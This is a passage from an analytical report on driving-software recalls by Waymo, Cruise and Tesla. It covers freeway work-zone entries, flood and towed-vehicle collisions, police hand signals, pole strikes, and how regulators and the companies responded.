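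The agency had reviewed 956 crashes and sorted 467 of them into three patterns. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer by putting pressure on the steering wheel.

Tesla agreed to the recall without accepting the agency's analysis. Its update made the warnings more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks on the driver when Autosteer was used outside controlled-access highways or as the car approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose access to Autosteer.

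NHTSA opened recall query RQ24-009 in April 2024, about four months later, and soon listed 20 crashes in Teslas that had the update. In its own tests with the driver-monitoring camera covered, the agency found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the agency's concerns but were not part of the recall, much as Waymo later did with school buses.

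The tests and the optional settings are better evidence that the fix was incomplete than the twenty crashes among two million cars, because they show ways a driver could avoid the update's effects. Tesla had promised to encourage attention, and no warning will stop every distracted driver, so crashes could continue even if the update worked. To judge the update by crashes, investigators would need the number per mile with Autosteer on, before and after the update, and ideally the share in which the driver had stopped watching the road.

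A stricter attention check would also do little to prevent some of the crashes. A car can slide off an icy bend while its driver is watching the road carefully, and preventing that may require Autosteer to slow the car or not operate at all. If such crashes continued after the recall, they would be weak evidence about whether the new warnings worked.

The remedy could conceivably have added to the accidental shut-offs. Autosteer checks for a driver's hands partly by sensing a light force on the steering wheel, but a firmer pull turns it off. If the car prompts drivers to apply that force more often, they have more chances to pull too hard and turn Autosteer off without noticing. NHTSA has not reported that this happened, but it could check by comparing how often drivers turned off Autosteer within a few seconds of a warning, before and after the update.

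The query was still open a year after it began, past the agency's eight-month target. Tesla has kept changing how its cars monitor drivers, and in version 15 of Full Self-Driving it relaxed the checks in the faster speed profiles. Investigators who test a current Tesla may therefore no longer be testing the 2023 remedy.

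## New roads and weather: freeway work zones and floods

In November 2025 Waymo began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Within a year the cars had driven into closed freeway lanes or work zones at least 24 times. Waymo recalled its software twice over these entries, and California barred its driverless cars from all freeways in the state. A flooded road in San Antonio led to another recall in spring 2026. In each case Waymo restricted where or when the cars could drive before working on their driving behavior.

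The known freeway entries fall into four groups:

| 2026 | Entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then installed new software from 16 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the operating domain on 6 November |
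| 9 November | 3 | Stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide |

### Two ways into a work zone

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs, drove past them and entered planned work zones. Planned closures should be the easiest to avoid, because a company can mark the ramp as closed on its map before any car sets out. Waymo lifted its April restrictions after making operational changes, including better awareness of closures. These changes may have dealt with closed ramps, but they did not prevent cars from entering work zones in May.

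On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off the closed lane next to theirs. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the work zone "and/or" had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company did not say how many of the seven cars each cause affected.

The second cause can send a car into a closed lane even when the software has recognised the cones. For example, a planner that compares paths by adding up penalties might assign 50 points to staying behind a truck that is braking hard and 20 to crossing a line of cones, so it would choose the closed lane. That lane is also likely to be empty, so it would score better on most other measures of risk too. Waymo did not name the hazards its cars were avoiding, but hazards such as late merges and sudden queues are common in work zones, so a car would tend to face this choice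 right beside a closed lane.

A car about to hit a stopped vehicle should swerve across the cones into an empty closed lane if it has no better option. Waymo's use of the word "inappropriately" suggests that its cars did this for lesser hazards.

Waymo's cars had encountered traffic cones on city streets for years, but they have much less time to respond on a freeway. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop, needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 140 metres from 65 mph. Software that recognises a closure from 50 metres away could therefore work well in the city but poorly on a freeway.

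In the city, a car that can't interpret a situation can also stop and request help from a remote assistant. On a freeway at 65 mph, it would travel 290 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer, and stopping in a live lane is dangerous. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) makes a similar point about remote help on fast roads. It adds that after sudden roadworks, a car's stored map may not match what its sensors detect, so the car has to interpret moved cones, temporary barriers and workers' directions.

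Many of the entries came in batches, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. This is expected when a fleet shares its software, because if one car misjudges a closure, the next is likely to misjudge it too. The 24 entries may therefore have involved far fewer than 24 closures. Waymo might have kept some of the later cars out if it had blocked that stretch of road for the rest of the fleet after the first entry. But a car that doesn't recognise a work zone can't report that it has entered one, so the warning would have to come from somewhere else, such as a passenger or the police.

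### The June software

Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles. In its June report, Waymo promised "software improvements" and better performance around freeway work zones but gave almost no detail. According to the much more detailed amended report from July, the new software recognises freeway work zones more reliably and gives them more weight relative to other hazards, which directly addresses the two causes.

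The remedy also covers cases in which a car enters a work zone anyway. The car now slows down when it detects that it may be in one, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also enabled remote assistants to do more to help a car in a work zone, and changed its operations to identify planned closures and make cars less likely to enter them.

Slowing down for a possible work zone is sensible because it does little harm if there isn't one. If the software estimates only a 30 per cent chance that the car has entered a work zone, the car shouldn't swerve out of its lane, but it can slow down to gain time to check. However, a car that slows on an open freeway for work zones that aren't there puts the drivers behind it at risk, as Teslas did when they braked for no reason.

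A ride in May shows why these backup measures matter. Elliot Slade told CBS News that his Waymo sped up in a work zone with police in the distance. The police chased the car before it left the freeway. The software may have treated the lane as open and empty, which would explain the acceleration. The June changes address both the speed and the response to police, but only if the software detects a possible work zone.

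Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after it had stopped. It finished installing the software on 29 June. Presumably only cars with the new software drove on freeways in those first days, though Waymo did not confirm this.

### Eleven more entries

The first entry in Waymo's next freeway recall dates from 1 October, 14 weeks after the cars returned. This gap is only weak evidence that the June software worked and that something went wrong later, because about five months had passed between the launch of freeway service and the first entry in the June recall, before the cars had the fix.

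The rates during the two bad periods are also similar. Waymo's cars made 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Both periods start and end with an entry, so both overstate the usual rate, but they should do so by a similar amount. Waymo had more cars by the autumn and had added freeways in Austin in September, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen. But so many of the entries came in batches that the counts are too uneven to establish even a moderate improvement.

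On 6 November Waymo changed its operating domain so that its cars would meet fewer closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, calls the 6 November change a software update, while Infobae calls it a change of operating domain. The difference matters because narrowing the domain would leave the cars just as likely to misjudge any closure they still met.

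The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, described three cars entering a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. These were probably not the three cars from 9 November. If their entries are among the eight earlier ones in the recall, then six of the autumn's 11 entries happened on two days, and the change of 6 November may have been a response to the entries of 5 November.

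The new recall, 26E086, describes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. (Wilkins attributes these words to the DMV but links them to the recall report.) The phrase does not mention the second cause in June, the priority of other hazards. The June software may have fixed that problem but not the trouble with recognition, or Waymo may have chosen broader wording.

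### California's ban and the national pause

On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation and testing on all California freeways. It concluded that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present. The order became public on 17 November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

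Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The same is true of all the entries in both freeway recalls, but 24 entries are too few to be very reassuring. Even if one entry in ten led to a collision, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none in 24, and a higher chance if the entries came in batches with similar conditions. Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept after two similar batches in the spring.

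A work zone collision could also be unusually serious because the people there are on foot. According to Infobae, transport unions and road workers' associations warned that crews often rely on eye contact with drivers to stay safe, which is impossible with a driverless car.

The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. Highway patrol cars were running a traffic break, in which police slow every lane behind them, and a Waymo car tried to get past. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the car drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. The June software may not have helped, because it improved the response to emergency vehicles for cars that suspected they were in a work zone, and a traffic break can happen on an ordinary stretch of road with no cones.

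To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its driverless cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, so a fix for closed lanes alone would not be enough. The DMV has not given a timetable.

The ban gives someone outside Waymo a say in whether the next fix is good enough. Waymo told Reuters that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily in the spring, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). It resumed in June once it had its own remedy. In January, Koopman had complained that state regulators had imposed no visible consequence on Waymo for passing school buses. California imposed one in November for a different problem, restricting only the kind of driving that had gone wrong.

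Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and continued its service on city streets, at more than half a million trips a week.

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, along with a recall over police hand signals, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's system. The June recall covered only the fifth generation, because other vehicles could not yet drive on freeways without a human driver. The wider scope suggests that Waymo had since prepared its newer vehicles for freeways too, so the domain may have grown over the summer to cover both a new city and new hardware. On 30 November Rivers reported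 that Waymo was still working on a final remedy, and the cars stay off freeways in the meantime.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, the day after the five Phoenix entries, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. The flood swept the car into a creek, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026).

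The car's sensors had detected the water, but the software responded poorly when it was unsure whether the car could get through. Waymo described the defect as a tendency on higher-speed roads to slow for such water without stopping. The company did not explain why, but a plausible reason is that stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind. Most wet patches are shallow, but their depth is hard to judge because cameras and lidar mainly detect the surface of muddy water. A car that stopped for every large puddle would therefore often create this risk unnecessarily.

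Slowing down is a good compromise for a shallow puddle because it reduces the risk of skidding, but it does little for deep water, which can carry away a slow car as easily as a fast one. It would be better for the car to slow down early enough to stop before the water if it still can't rule out a flood. It could then turn around or ask for help.

Waymo changed the operating domain on the day of the incident, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The school bus recall had taken ten weeks from the first known event. Recall 26E026 covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which already had the interim remedy when the board met.

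That remedy combined weather limits with map changes. Waymo said it was refining its operations in intense rain and limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur. For example, it could suspend service in part of a city when heavy rain is forecast, or mark a low-lying road as closed on the map so the cars plan routes around it. The filing's reference to "additional" restrictions suggests that Waymo already had some such limits and that they had not kept the car off the flooded road.

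The new limits did not keep the cars out of floodwater either. In May, CBS News reported that Waymo had paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. All of the affected cars had received the interim remedy by then. Some of those streets may have had speed limits too low to be covered by the recall. That would also be concerning, because it would mean the cars had trouble with floods on slower roads too.

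Waymo said in May that it was working on additional software safeguards, but it does not seem to have filed the amended report that NHTSA requested. The cars may have received better flood software in an ordinary release, but without that report, the public can't tell whether Waymo has corrected the original behaviour or still relies on forecasts and maps.

### Restricting the domain as a remedy

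The number of failures depends on how often cars meet a hazard and how often they misjudge it. A narrower operating domain reduces the encounters, while new software reduces the rate of misjudgment. If cars meet 1,000 closed lanes a month and misjudge one in 200, they will enter five. Keeping them away from 80 per cent of the closures would cut that to one, provided the remaining closures are no harder to judge than the ones avoided.

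A company can avoid the closures it knows about, such as a ramp closure that the road agency announced last week. The remaining closures may well be harder for its cars. They include those where crews start early, put their cones in a different place or respond to a crash, and the car's map is most likely to be wrong about them. Flood limits have the same problem, because a company can easily plan for a storm in the forecast but not for a creek that rises in ten minutes.

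This may be why the partial limits did so poorly, since they depend on accurate information. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again three days after the change of 6 November, and drove into flooded streets within weeks of the new weather limits. The limits may still have helped, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many entries they prevented.

A complete ban on freeways doesn't depend on such information, because a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, however poor its software is. The ban also takes effect within hours. Because it involves no new driving behaviour, it is much less likely than a software update to introduce a regression.

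Keeping the cars off freeways still has drawbacks. Trips that would have used a freeway move to city streets, where they take longer and the cars encounter more pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. Some passengers will choose a human-driven car instead. Waymo's driverless cars also gain no freeway experience during the pause, although the specialists who continue to test there can collect much of the same data. These drawbacks seem clearly worth accepting for a short period to protect road crews, but they grow if a temporary measure lasts for months, as the flood limits apparently have.

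Restrictions can also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If Waymo returns to freeways with both new software and a long list of closures to avoid, either could explain a drop in the number of cars entering closed areas. The company could test the software separately by having test drivers take it past known closures and recording the maneuvers it attempts.

### Whether an update was to blame

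Waymo did not attribute any of the three defects to a particular release. It had named the August 2025 release in the school bus recall, so the omission here is weak evidence that these defects were not regressions. However, Waymo left the cause field blank in both spring filings and may not have wanted to disclose another bad update.

Both spring filings cover systems from March 2022, Waymo's usual start date. The flood recall ends on 20 April 2026 and the freeway recall on 19 May, the days Waymo restricted where the systems could drive. For the flood recall, Waymo distinguished the affected systems by the "operational changes" of 20 April, not by a new version of the code. The same software could therefore be defective one day and outside the recall's definition the next, because Waymo had changed where it was allowed to drive.

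That fits an existing flaw that was exposed when the cars began driving in a wider range of conditions. Waymo encouraged the same view of the November recalls when it described them as part of scaling "to more complex driving environments", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company has an interest in this explanation, since it sounds better than a faulty update, but it is the most plausible one for the spring entries into closed freeway lanes. The cars had only recently begun to carry the public on freeways, and a planner that had learned to treat cones as a minor obstacle at 25 mph could have kept doing so at freeway speeds.

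The five months without a reported entry are harder to explain. If the flaw was there from the start, the cars should have met some closures over the winter. They may have driven few freeway miles at first, or crews may have closed fewer lanes. Waymo may also have left out earlier entries, since its chronology mentions "other events" without describing them. A software release in early 2026 could also have made the cars worse at recognising closures, and nothing in the public record rules that out.

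The autumn entries are a better candidate for a regression. Waymo had presumably tested the June software on the kinds of closure that had caused trouble in the spring. If the cars then handled such closures well all summer and began to fail in October, a later release may have undone part of the fix. The new freeway service in Austin and the newer vehicles could also explain the change, especially if most of the entries happened there or in those vehicles. But the Austin launch doesn't explain the three cars near Burlingame, in the Bay Area, where Waymo had offered freeway trips for a year.

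There is even less evidence in the flood case. The filing describes a single event, and cars encounter deep water on fast roads so rarely that the weakness could have existed for years without causing an accident.

Waymo could answer the question by running its releases from November 2025, March 2026, June 2026 and October 2026 on the sensor recordings it probably already has from each closure, and comparing how far away each release recognised the cones. Closed-loop simulation would be needed to see what each release would do next, because an earlier one might have approached in a different lane or at a different speed. The autumn failures were a regression if the June release stayed out of the lanes that the October release entered. If all four releases entered them, the flaw was already present when Waymo first opened freeways to the public.

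## Vehicles and people whose movements were misjudged

Waymo's software failed to recognise work zones at some closed freeway lanes. In four other recalls, the software detected the relevant vehicle or person but misjudged what would happen next. Two of these recalls came from Waymo and two from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which ran a driverless service in San Francisco.

| Recall | Vehicles | Crash | Fix installed | Report filed |
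|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22E-072, Cruise: left turn | 80 | 3 June 2022 | 6 July 2022 | August 2022 |
| 23E-029, Cruise: articulated bus | 300 | 23 March 2023 | 25 March 2023 | April 2023 |
| 24E-013, Waymo: towed pickup | 444 | 11 December 2023 (two collisions) | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | February 2024 |
| 26E087, Waymo: police officer | 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 | November 2026 |

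### The towed pickup

Waymo issued its first recall after two of its cars hit the same pickup while a tow truck was pulling it backwards through Phoenix. The tow truck was driving straight along the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. The first Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and the second car hit the pickup several minutes later. Neither car had passengers, and the collisions caused no injuries.

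According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the rearmost axle of the towed vehicle was steered well to one side. A pickup towed backwards typically has its rear wheels off the ground, while its front wheels, which steer, roll behind. Unless they are locked straight, the front wheels can push the pickup to one side and hold it there as long as the tow truck keeps moving.

Waymo blamed the wrong forecast on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, but did not explain what its software had expected. The software may have expected the pickup to swing back into line, as a trailer does after a turn, or it may have treated the pickup as a separate vehicle that would move along the line of its own body. The pickup's trailing end was in the Waymo car's lane and its leading end was in the turning lane, so in either case the software would have predicted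 that the pickup was about to move left, out of the car's way.

Driving software updates its forecasts many times a second, so it usually corrects an ordinary mistake quickly. For example, if it predicts that a car will turn and the car goes straight, the forecast soon changes. The pickup stayed at the same angle, so the software could have repeated its mistake in every new forecast. Comparing the last few seconds of forecasts with the pickup's actual path would have exposed the error.

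The software probably had time for such a check. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces Waymo's report to the agency on one of the collisions, which lists a speed of 35 mph and clear weather. Waymo described both collisions as contacts at low relative speed, so the cars were gaining on the pickup slowly. At a difference of 5 mph, a car takes about nine seconds to close a gap of 20 metres.

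### Why the second car hit it too

Waymo's cars share software, so once the first had hit the pickup, another approaching in the same lane was likely to hit it too, although a small difference in speed or position could have changed the software's forecast of the pickup's movement. By comparison, if one human driver in 50 would misjudge the pickup and hit it, and drivers make this mistake independently, the chance that the next two would both hit it is 1 in 2,500.

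As with the batches of freeway entries, counting the two collisions separately would exaggerate how often Waymo's cars met the hazard. But the second collision made a faulty sensor on one car a much less likely explanation.

Waymo could in principle have used the first collision to protect the second car. A car can detect that it has hit something, even if it misses a work zone, and Waymo could then have paused nearby cars or directed them to keep away from the tow truck. But it had only a few minutes, and a truck moving at 35 mph covers almost three miles in five minutes. Staff would have had to pause cars over a wide area before they understood what had gone wrong, though a short pause would have caused little disruption.

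The filing covers all software from 17 March 2022, Waymo's usual start date, until the corrected release of 20 December 2023, and does not link the failure to a particular release. In the school bus recall, by contrast, Waymo named the August 2025 release and explained how changed predictions had triggered the failure. The towing fault looks more like a latent flaw that Waymo discovered when its cars first encountered a pickup in this position.

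Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare". According to Waymo, its cars had driven over 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024. If they meet one such pickup every 10 million miles, the larger fleet of October 2025 would meet one about every five weeks. Waymo's later recalls were for other faults, which is weak evidence that this fix worked.

The company also judged the risk to be low, but its Safety Board decided on a recall after five discussions with NHTSA. The board cited the "unique characteristics of these collisions", which probably included that the second car made the same error as the first.

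### Cruise's left turn

On the night of 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, one without a green arrow. An oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path.

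A safety feature called the reflexive planner then braked hard to prevent a head-on collision. But the other vehicle left its lane, went straight through the intersection and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. The crash happened at 11 p.m., according to ABC 17 News' *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*.

The vehicle's lane was good evidence that it would turn right, but its speed was evidence against a turn. On a curve with a radius of 12 metres, typical of a right turn in a city, a vehicle at 40 mph would need a sideways acceleration of about 2.7 g, and ordinary tyres can provide about 1 g at most. The driver could still have turned by braking hard over the last 20 metres or so, so the prediction was reasonable at a distance. A turn became less likely as the vehicle approached without slowing. Cruise did not publish how the software's estimate changed during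 the approach.

Cruise argued that its car had chosen the option with the least potential for a serious collision. That could well be true, given the car's prediction that the other vehicle would turn. For example, assume that braking leads to a hit to the rear side only if the other vehicle goes straight, and that continuing leads to a head-on crash only if it turns. If the head-on crash counts as 10 units of harm and the rear-side hit as 4, braking is the better choice when the chance of a turn is above about 29 per cent. Braking is therefore the correct choice for a planner that puts the chance of a turn near 100 per cent, and engineers would have to improve the prediction to improve the decision.

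But this argument covers only the last moment. The car had already begun to turn across the path of a vehicle going 15 mph over the limit, and a cautious driver might have waited for it to pass. Cruise's filing does not give the distance between the two vehicles when the turn began, so outsiders can't judge whether starting the turn was a mistake. The police found the other driver most at fault, but a driverless car still has to cope with people who speed or use the wrong lane.

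Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. Because this is a single event, the 95 per cent interval for the rate is wide, from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. In most of those turns, nobody was speeding in a turning lane, so they provide little evidence of how the software handled this situation.

The recall applied to the release of 13 May 2022, which was three weeks old at the time of the crash. Cruise named that release because its 80 cars were running it. The company did not claim that the release had introduced the faulty prediction or that an earlier version would have avoided the crash, so the recall does not establish a regression.

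Cruise first disabled unprotected left turns and reduced the area where its cars could drive. It installed new software on 6 July and gradually brought the turns back. The update improved predictions "in various ways", including in conditions like those of the crash, and Cruise determined that the new software would have taken a path that avoided the crash. Checking the software against the original crash is a sensible test of the repair, but it covers only one speeding vehicle at one intersection.

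Cruise emphasised that it filed for the sake of transparency. Its fuller account, the *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), adds that NHTSA had suggested a recall notice as the right way to inform the public, and that Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position".

### The bus with a hidden front section

The crash that Cruise most clearly traced to a software change happened nine months later, on 23 March 2023. One of its driverless cars was following an articulated city bus, whose front and rear sections were connected by a flexible joint, on Haight Street in San Francisco. The bus pulled out from a stop into the car's lane and then slowed to a halt. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph.

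Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives three conditions for the error:

- the software had first detected both sections of the vehicle
- the rear section then completely hid the front one
- the vehicle slowed down close to the car within a few seconds of the front disappearing from view.

The software treated the two sections as connected, so it predicted that the rear would follow the front. Once the front was hidden, the software wrongly estimated that the front was still moving forward. It therefore predicted that the rear would keep moving too, even though the rear was visibly slowing down.

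The car might have done better if it had never detected the front section of the bus, because it would then have relied only on the back of a slowing vehicle, which is all that most drivers need to avoid a rear-end collision. Modelling the joint makes sense when a long bus turns a corner, because its two halves point in different directions. But the software was wrong to give its estimate of the hidden front half more weight than its direct measurement of the visible rear half.

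Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable", according to Claims Journal (2023). This makes the crash harder to excuse than the one in 2022, in which the other driver was speeding and left a turning lane to go straight. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2023) noted that the software error could also affect predictions for tractor trailers.

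Cruise wrote that it had introduced the part of the software responsible in a release on 12 January 2023. This is the only one of the four failures that a company attributed to a particular release. It is probably a regression, because Cruise had little reason to blame its own update if the older software had the same fault, but Cruise did not publish a test of the previous version in the same situation.

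The faulty software was in use for 70 days before the crash and remained through a second release in February. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, so Cruise's cars had probably followed many of them without trouble in that time. The three conditions explain why, since the software had better information if the bus's front stayed partly visible or the bus slowed a little later. The software could easily have passed a test with an articulated bus unless the bus happened to hide its own front and then brake.

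Cruise updated all 300 cars within two days of the crash. The first corrected version has the February release's number plus a suffix, which suggests a small patch. Cruise determined that the scenario would not recur, but the filing does not describe what the patch changed. The company kept evaluating the update after installing it. Installing it so soon was a reasonable risk if the change was small, since every car on the road had the fault, but two days left little time to look for new problems.

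Government Technology reported that Vogt said the software's performance had not been good enough and that voluntary recalls of this kind would probably become "commonplace". Public evidence on whether the fix lasted is limited because Cruise stopped its driverless service about seven months later, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

### The officer behind passing traffic

On 8 May 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then passed between the car and the officer. When the intersection seemed clear, the car entered and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

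The crash probably happened in Austin. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* on a Waymo collision there in May 2026 also describes police directing traffic and a car that stopped, then moved off after the cross traffic cleared. It gives a speed of 8 mph and no reported injuries. The exact date is redacted, so the match is unconfirmed.

TecnoAndroid concluded that the software had not stored the officer's gesture, which fits the sequence of events well. But the software could also have stored the instruction and let it expire after a set time, or treated the gap in traffic as its turn to go. Each case would need a different fix. Waymo's public statement, as Engadget reported it, says only that the update improves how the cars respond to manual traffic control.

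The car couldn't see the vehicle it hit until that vehicle emerged from behind the large obstruction, so the intersection looked clear. An officer who can see both roads often stops a driver for this reason. A car that treats the officer's gesture as mere evidence about whether the road is clear will ignore it when its own view seems good enough. It should treat the gesture as an order that stands until the officer changes it.

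Waymo began installing the fix in mid-September, about 18 weeks after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It had begun installing the towed-pickup fix after nine days, even though a pickup at that angle must be far less common than an officer directing traffic. The later fix may have taken longer because it was harder, or because the collision was minor and Waymo gave it a lower priority.

Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, more than six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributed the delay partly to talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. Those talks could explain a late notice, because the two sides may have disagreed about what counts as a defect. They are a weaker explanation for a late repair, because Waymo didn't need the agency's view to decide that a car should stay stopped after an officer has told it to.

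Neither TecnoAndroid nor AutoSpies mentions an update that introduced the fault. The recall covers Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and apparently its entire driverless fleet. A fault shared by two generations of equipment is more likely to come from the software's general design than from one bad update, but an update installed on both could also have caused it.

### Repairing one situation or a general weakness

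Engineers can fix a rare failure by training the software on that exact situation. For the towed pickup, they could add examples of vehicles towed at odd angles to the training data and then replay both collisions. This kind of fix is quick to write and easy to check, and it changes little else, so it is less likely to cause a regression in ordinary driving.

But the next unusual object may be something other than a pickup, such as a boat trailer with a broken wheel or a car sliding sideways on ice. A broader repair would make the software rely less on its forecast whenever an object keeps moving differently from what it predicted. The car would then slow down or leave more room, even if the software couldn't identify the cause of the strange movement. The same principle might have helped with the speeding vehicle in 2022, which kept approaching too fast to make the turn that Cruise's software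 predicted.

A broader repair would affect nearly every trip, because cyclists wobble and drivers hesitate. A car that slowed for each small surprise would be tiresome for its passengers and dangerous for the traffic behind it. Engineers would have to choose how large a mismatch the car should respond to, then test the change on many ordinary drives. Waymo and Cruise could reasonably install a narrow repair first and work on the general weakness afterwards, but neither company commits to that second step in any of the three filings on misjudged vehicles.

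The handling of objects and people that the software can no longer detect is a good example of a general weakness, because the bus and officer errors seem to call for opposite changes. Cruise's software relied too heavily on its estimate of a bus section that was no longer in view, while Waymo's apparently gave too little weight to an earlier instruction from an officer it could no longer detect. Retaining all information for longer would help with the officer but could make the bus error worse.

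A vehicle can change speed or direction while it is hidden. If a bus travelling at 15 mph starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared, after three seconds it is 9 metres short of where a steady speed would have taken it. An estimate of a hidden vehicle's movement should therefore become less certain with every second, and anything the sensors can still measure should override it. An instruction, such as an order to stop, normally stays in force even if a passing lorry hides it from view.

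An officer's instruction to stop cannot apply indefinitely. The officer may wave the car on while a lorry blocks the view, or leave once the traffic lights are working again. A car that waited forever for a signal it had missed would block the intersection. It could ask a remote assistant after a while, but the assistant relies on the same cameras and may not see the officer either. Creeping forward for a better view is sometimes the best option, but it would be a poor choice if the officer had stopped the car to let a fire engine through.

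Waymo could test this behaviour by taking recordings of officers directing traffic, removing the officer from the sensor data for two, five or ten seconds, and checking in simulation that the car stays where it is. It would also need recordings in which the officer waves the car on or walks away, to check that the car eventually moves. Replaying the crash of 8 May would show only that the car now waits behind that particular line of cross traffic.

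It will take longer to judge the corrected software by its performance on the road. When Waymo filed the recall, the last cars to receive the software had been running it for 13 days.

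## Collisions with poles, gates and chains

Waymo recalled its driving software in June 2024 after a car drove into a utility pole, and again in May 2025 over 16 collisions with chains and gates. Nobody was hurt, and the cars were moving slowly in the collisions for which speeds were published. NHTSA was concerned partly because a human driver would rarely make such mistakes. It wrote in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) that several crashes involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

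### The pole in the Phoenix alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car driving through a Phoenix alley to pick up a passenger hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph as it pulled over. The alley's poles stood at street level, not on a kerb, and a yellow line marked where to drive, according to Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole*.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a collision, all of which had to be true:

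- the pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the drivable surface
- the perception software had given the pole a low damage score
- the pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover
- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo did not define "hard road edge", but the term presumably means a boundary the car must not cross, such as a kerb or a wall. A car may cross a painted line to pull over, so the yellow line would not have given the same protection.

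These conditions help explain how a wrong damage score could go unnoticed. The score mattered only when nothing else kept the car away from a pole. Most city poles stand behind a kerb, so a car that stays off the kerb also misses the pole. A parked car or a rubbish bin beside the pole could have the same effect.

### How a wrong cost defeats correct detection

In a planner that compares paths by adding up penalties, the penalty for hitting an object depends on how likely the collision is and how much harm it would do. Waymo has not published how its planner uses the damage score, but a simplified example shows the problem.

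Suppose the car can either stop at the side of the alley, where its path runs into the pole, or stop further out, where it would partly block the alley and incur a penalty of 10 points. If the penalty for hitting the pole is 1,000 points, the car will stop further out. If a low damage score reduces that penalty to 5 points, the car will take the path into the pole. Better detection would not help, because raising the software's confidence that the pole is there from 90 to 100 per cent would raise the expected penalty only from 4.5 points to 5, still below the 10 points for blocking the alley.

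To avoid phantom braking, driving software has to give low scores to things a car can safely drive through, such as plastic bags, leaves and steam. But a car moving at 8 mph can stop in about two metres, and stopping in an alley rarely puts anyone at risk. The software could therefore treat uncertain objects as solid during a slow pullover and be more selective about which ones it brakes for on a fast road.

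Waymo did not explain why the pole had a low damage score. The software may have misclassified it as something soft, such as a shrub or a flexible plastic post, or it may have identified the pole correctly and still given it the wrong score. According to The Drive, the update gave telephone poles a higher damage score, which suggests that scoring was at least part of the problem.

### Changes to the software and the map

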